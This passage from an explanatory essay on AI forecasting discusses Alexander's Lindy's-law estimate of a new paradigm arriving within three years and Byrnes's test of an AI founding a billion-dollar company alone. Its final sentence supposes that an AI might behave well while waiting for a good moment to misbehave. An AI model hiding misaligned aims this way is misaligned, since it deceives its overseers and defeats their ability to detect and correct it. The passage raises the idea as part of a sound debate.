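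A new paradigm may also arrive soon enough to cut short the period of smooth growth. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time has an even chance of lasting as long again. If a method has dominated for a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is a/(a + t). Language models of the current type are about nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The rule is very crude, but because AI research is growing rapidly, Alexander thinks it is more likely to underestimate the chance of an advance than to overestimate it.

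Progress would be much better evidence if it continued smoothly through the abilities that the core is supposed to explain. Byrnes's test is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. If language models reached that point gradually and behaved well throughout, believers in a core would have to explain why neither the jump in ability nor the breakdown in alignment had happened. Even then, an AI with a good reason to wait before misbehaving could behave well for longer.
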